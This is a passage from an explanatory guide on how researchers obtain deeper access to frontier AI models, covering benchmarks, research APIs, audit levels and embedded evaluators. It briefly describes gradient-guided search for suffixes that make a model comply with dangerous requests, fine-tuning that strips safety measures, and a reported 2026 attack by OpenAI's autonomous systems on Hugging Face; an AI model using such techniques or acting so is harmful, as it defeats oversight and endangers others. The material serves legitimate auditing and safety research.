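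Hilbig's political science comparison from May 2026, mentioned earlier, gives a more recent measure for one kind of work. The tasks included identifying the stance, tone or topic of a text, and all nine models labeled the same 293 to 500 items per task. These five had the highest average F1 scores among those with published figures:

| Model | Where it ran | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | API | 0.668 |
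| GPT-5.5 | API | 0.660 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Laptop | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | API | 0.647 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | API | 0.632 |

Hilbig considers the differences among the top four too small to rank them reliably. The best laptop model matched or beat the best API model on 9 of the 34 tasks. On the simplest tasks, the best API models averaged 0.740 and the best laptop models 0.735. On the most complex tasks, which had many categories or required several labels per item, the API models averaged 0.605 and the laptop models 0.555.

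Those last comparisons use the best model for each task, which Hilbig could identify only after scoring all the answers. A researcher has to choose a model beforehand, so Hilbig recommends testing several on 100 to 300 hand-labeled examples. Some of the gap may come from the settings, because OpenAI's models reasoned at medium effort while the laptop models had reasoning switched off.

The laptop was fast enough for ordinary projects. The median time for 500 items ranged from about 5 minutes with Qwen3 30B to 29 minutes with Gemma 4 31B. Putting ten items in each prompt usually saved time, but it made Gemma 4 26B return unusable answers for 72% of the items in one task. GPT-5.5 failed on 68% of the items in another, so this method can fail with both open-weight and hosted models.

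These numbers measure the gap between commercial models and open-weight ones small enough for a laptop, on short labeling tasks. They don't show how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out later, and a model like Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B. The gap was also larger on complex tasks, so the results may not hold for agents or long reasoning. For those, researchers should run a pilot with the strongest open-weight model they can use.

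Open weights also leave much of a model's history unknown. Some of Hilbig's tasks use public datasets, and the models may have seen the correct labels in training. A researcher who has Gemma's weights would still need to search the training data to find out.

Fully open models remove this obstacle. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models along with the weights. A researcher could search OLMo's training data for a test question, then run the question on successive checkpoints to see when the model learned the answer. Few developers release this much, so researchers studying training have far fewer models to choose from than those who only need activations.

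## Requesting deeper access from a provider

A researcher who needs to study Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 itself can ask the provider for more than the commercial API offers. Requests range from free credits to a desk in the provider's office. Individual researchers can apply for the smaller forms of support, but only a few organizations, most of them AI safety specialists, have obtained the largest.

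### Credits, retired models and extra functions

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free API credits for work on AI safety and alignment, so a linguist who wants to test subject-verb agreement may not qualify. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or credits, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

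Anthropic accepts applications for continued access to retired models. This should be one of the easier kinds of access for a provider to grant, because customers have already used the models and reopening them reveals little. The main cost is hardware. If a model fits on four H100 cards at a total of $10 per hour, running it for a week costs $1,680, and a larger model costs more. One scheduled week therefore costs the provider much less than keeping the model available indefinitely.

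Logits and fine-tuning are harder to get. OpenAI says it has given assessors early checkpoints, models with fewer safety measures and raw chains of thought (the model's unedited reasoning), but it doesn't mention logits or letting outsiders fine-tune a closed model. To test whether an attacker could make its open-weight gpt-oss models dangerous through fine-tuning, the company did the training itself. Outside assessors reviewed the method and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments.

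Researchers can propose the same arrangement for a closed model, in which they design the experiment and the provider runs it. This requires less trust from the provider, but the researchers have to rely on it to run the experiment as specified.

Deeper access also brings restrictions on publishing. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. One contract excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so a doctoral student testing one could need written permission before putting the results in a thesis. Another ends most confidentiality duties after two years but keeps them for trade secrets. The same excerpt exempts the results of noncommercial research on publicly released models, which is a good reason to request a released version whenever it is sufficient for the study.

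### Bucknall and Trager's research API

A research API would give vetted researchers more than the commercial API without handing over the weights. Bucknall and Trager recommended five core features, at least for sufficiently trusted researchers working on relevant projects:

| Feature | Example of its use |
|---|---|
| Information about the model's identity, size, training data and fine-tuning | Checking whether a certain training method could explain a behavior |
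| Logits and a choice of sampling algorithms | Scoring minimal pairs or running beam search |
| Stable versions that outlast newer releases | Repeating a published study |
| Fine-tuning, with details of the algorithm | Testing how harmful training data affects behavior |
| Families of models that differ in one respect | Testing whether a behavior depends on size |

The API might return logits for the most likely tokens at each position, or for tokens the user names. The sweater test described earlier needs the second option.

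The core list leaves out activations, although Bucknall and Trager's wider classification of access includes them. A researcher looking for the mechanism behind a model's refusal would therefore need more than the recommended core. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how soon interpretability could produce dependable safety tests. If it did produce them, the two expected access to internals to become more important.

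Commercial APIs have since moved away from two of the five recommendations. Most of the newest flagship models return no token probabilities, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Researchers now have to request functions that ordinary customers could buy in 2023.

### The argument that auditors need more than text

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give five reasons why inputs and outputs aren't enough:

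- A model can receive far too many different inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures.
- Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, for example by testing the model without its input and output filters.
- The results depend on the auditors' choice of questions. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault.
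- Explanations based only on outputs are often wrong, including the ones a model gives for its own decisions.
- Finding a failure this way says little about how to repair it. Training the model on the failed examples may leave the cause in place.

White-box access makes some searches much more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to find 20 tokens that, when added to a dangerous request, make the model comply. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 2 million ways to replace one of the 20. An auditor who sees only the model's text output must try replacements one by one. With gradients, a single backward pass estimates the effect of all 2 million, so the auditor can test only the few hundred most promising. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also look for harmful abilities that its safety training has hidden.

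But not all five problems require activations to solve. A provider can switch off its filters for the auditor, and OpenAI has given models without some safety measures to testers in biology and cybersecurity. In AuditBench, the best tools needed only control over the raw text that the model continued. An auditor could reasonably ask for that control first and request activations for questions it can't answer that way.

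Google took the opposing view in 2021, telling European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. They have interests too, since three of them worked at Apollo Research, which carries out audits of this kind.

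Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access. Auditors can run any analysis they like on the provider's machines but can't copy the model's parameters. NDIF gives researchers something close to this for open-weight models.

### Access levels proposed in January 2026

"Deeper access" can mean many things, so two papers from January 2026 propose standard levels. Charnock and colleagues base theirs on what an outside evaluator receives:

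| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or evaluations that decide whether to release |

The grey-box level (AL2) can include some activations as well as token probabilities, so it might be enough for a linear probe. Evaluators' time with a model has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. A researcher with full access for three days may learn less than one with logprobs for a month.

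*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Its lowest AI Assurance Level, AAL-1, matches the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

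An audit can rank high on the access scale and low on the assurance scale. For example, an auditor might read every activation in a model but still have to trust the company's claim that it is the model customers use.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

The clearest obligation to give outsiders access comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't spell out what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret their three access levels as matching the standards the Code mentions of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

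The Code's access terms concern evaluations of a model's risks, so they give a linguist or a social scientist no right to demand logits. Even a safety researcher benefits only if a company appoints them as an evaluator. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge also lets the companies choose whom they work with.

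### Evaluators inside the companies

The deepest access now goes to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. Apollo Research argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). External evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model shortly before release. But a model can cause harm while the company uses it internally, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research argues that final tests couldn't have caught problems like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because such problems arose much earlier in development.

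METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already tried broader access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team's six members received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

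METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. Readers can therefore treat the conclusions as informed expert judgment, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

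OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of what three of them will do, and the fourth, Transluce, published its own terms:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers |
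| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts |

Only Goodfire's agreement clearly includes access to internal states. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic may extend to activations, but its November assessment was about how much AI speeds up the company's research. None of these arrangements lets an independent academic run a patching experiment on a closed model and publish the result.

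Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It keeps editorial control and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

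Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under their agreement, if an OpenAI employee tells the team something important, the team can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the team can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

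### Who chooses the examiners

Critics object that a company under examination shouldn't pick its examiners and set their limits. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

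EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale researchers believed the limits on access could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive conclusion.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) questions METR's independence more broadly. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic could also revoke any authority METR has over it.

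This is a strong argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one against using it as a source of information. METR can report inconvenient facts without enforcement power, and it did disclose how much evidence Anthropic had removed. The harder problem is that providers may favor friendly researchers, in which case each published assessment could be honest while the collection as a whole is too favorable. Outsiders can't measure this bias unless providers publish the applications they turn down.

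*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes remedies including mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also recommends an independent body to oversee the auditors. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent work.

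### Testing the providers' reasons

Providers' general case for limiting access rests on what Toby Shevlane called structured access. The provider controls how people interact with a model to prevent them from using it to do harm, or from modifying or copying it to get around the controls. An ordinary API already works this way. The question is how much more a provider could offer vetted researchers without losing that protection.

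Theft of the weights is the most serious concern, but preventing it doesn't require withholding every internal number. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. If researchers' code ran on the provider's machines and each project could download at most 100 MB, a full copy would take the downloads of 1,400 projects. Probes and patching results are far smaller than 100 MB, so the cap would still allow much interpretability research. The cap wouldn't protect every secret, since even a few logprobs can reveal details of the architecture, and distillation requires only the model's text.

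Misuse is a better reason for caution, especially with fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety measures. A malicious evaluator could also plan a cyberattack with a model that never refuses requests. The provider can keep such models on its own premises, log what users do and delete fine-tuned versions after the project. These precautions make it easier to catch a dishonest researcher, but they don't stop the researcher from remembering a dangerous answer.

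Attackers can also steal credentials from honest researchers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information in either case, and the stolen key worked only for public models. An attacker with a key to a research API could do more damage, although the provider could cancel the key, whereas it can't recall stolen weights. Accounts that expire automatically and give each person only the functions they need would reduce the risk.

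Privacy matters when researchers want records of real use, because users' conversations can contain personal information. A study of activations on sentences the researcher wrote doesn't raise this problem. If a study needs real conversations, the provider can remove identifying details or let researchers read the conversations in a secure room.

The last concern is staff time. Someone has to vet the researchers, build the tools and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may lack people with the right experience. They suggest standard procedures and a single coordinator for each evaluation. The OrigaMI prototype suggests that interpretability tools needn't slow the servers much, but it doesn't reduce the hours spent on supervision. The demand on staff time probably explains the small number of partners better than security does.

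Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh these problems, partly because companies already volunteer for evaluations that the law doesn't require. That reasoning is weak, since it shows only that companies gain from the limited access they now give. The paper's practical safeguards are more persuasive, but some more ambitious ones aren't ready. Secure enclaves, for example, process data in a protected part of a computer but still require all parties to be online at once.

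### Writing the request

A good request begins with the exact claim the study should support and asks for the least access needed to support it. For example, it might say that the study tests whether one direction in the activations causes a named, released model to refuse dangerous requests. A provider cannot judge what access is necessary if the request says only, "We want to understand refusals in your model."

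Researchers may be able to test that claim without seeing any activations. The provider's server could run the refusal experiment described earlier, using 200 requests that the model refuses and 200 similar ones that it answers. It would calculate a direction from the two sets of activations, remove either that direction or a random one during new runs, and return only whether the model refused.

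This design also keeps dangerous answers on the server. But the researcher can't tell whether the server labels refusals correctly, so the request should ask to read a sample of answers on the provider's premises. It should also specify the model version, how long that version must stay available, and the number of runs. In case the provider can't offer interventions, the researcher can state in advance which narrower claim they could support with less access.

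The request should explain who will see the data, where the team will keep it and when they will delete it. For the refusal study, the team could keep the table of results and its own code permanently but leave the activations with the provider. A project that uses real conversations needs stricter rules and probably approval from the university's ethics board.

Publication terms belong in the first request, because researchers have little bargaining power after doing the work. The provider can reasonably ask to check a paper for confidential information within a fixed period, such as 30 days. The agreement should state that an unfavorable result isn't grounds for redaction. It should also let researchers describe the access they had, what the provider removed or declined, and how this affected their conclusions. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce have all obtained similar terms, which other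 researchers can cite as precedents.
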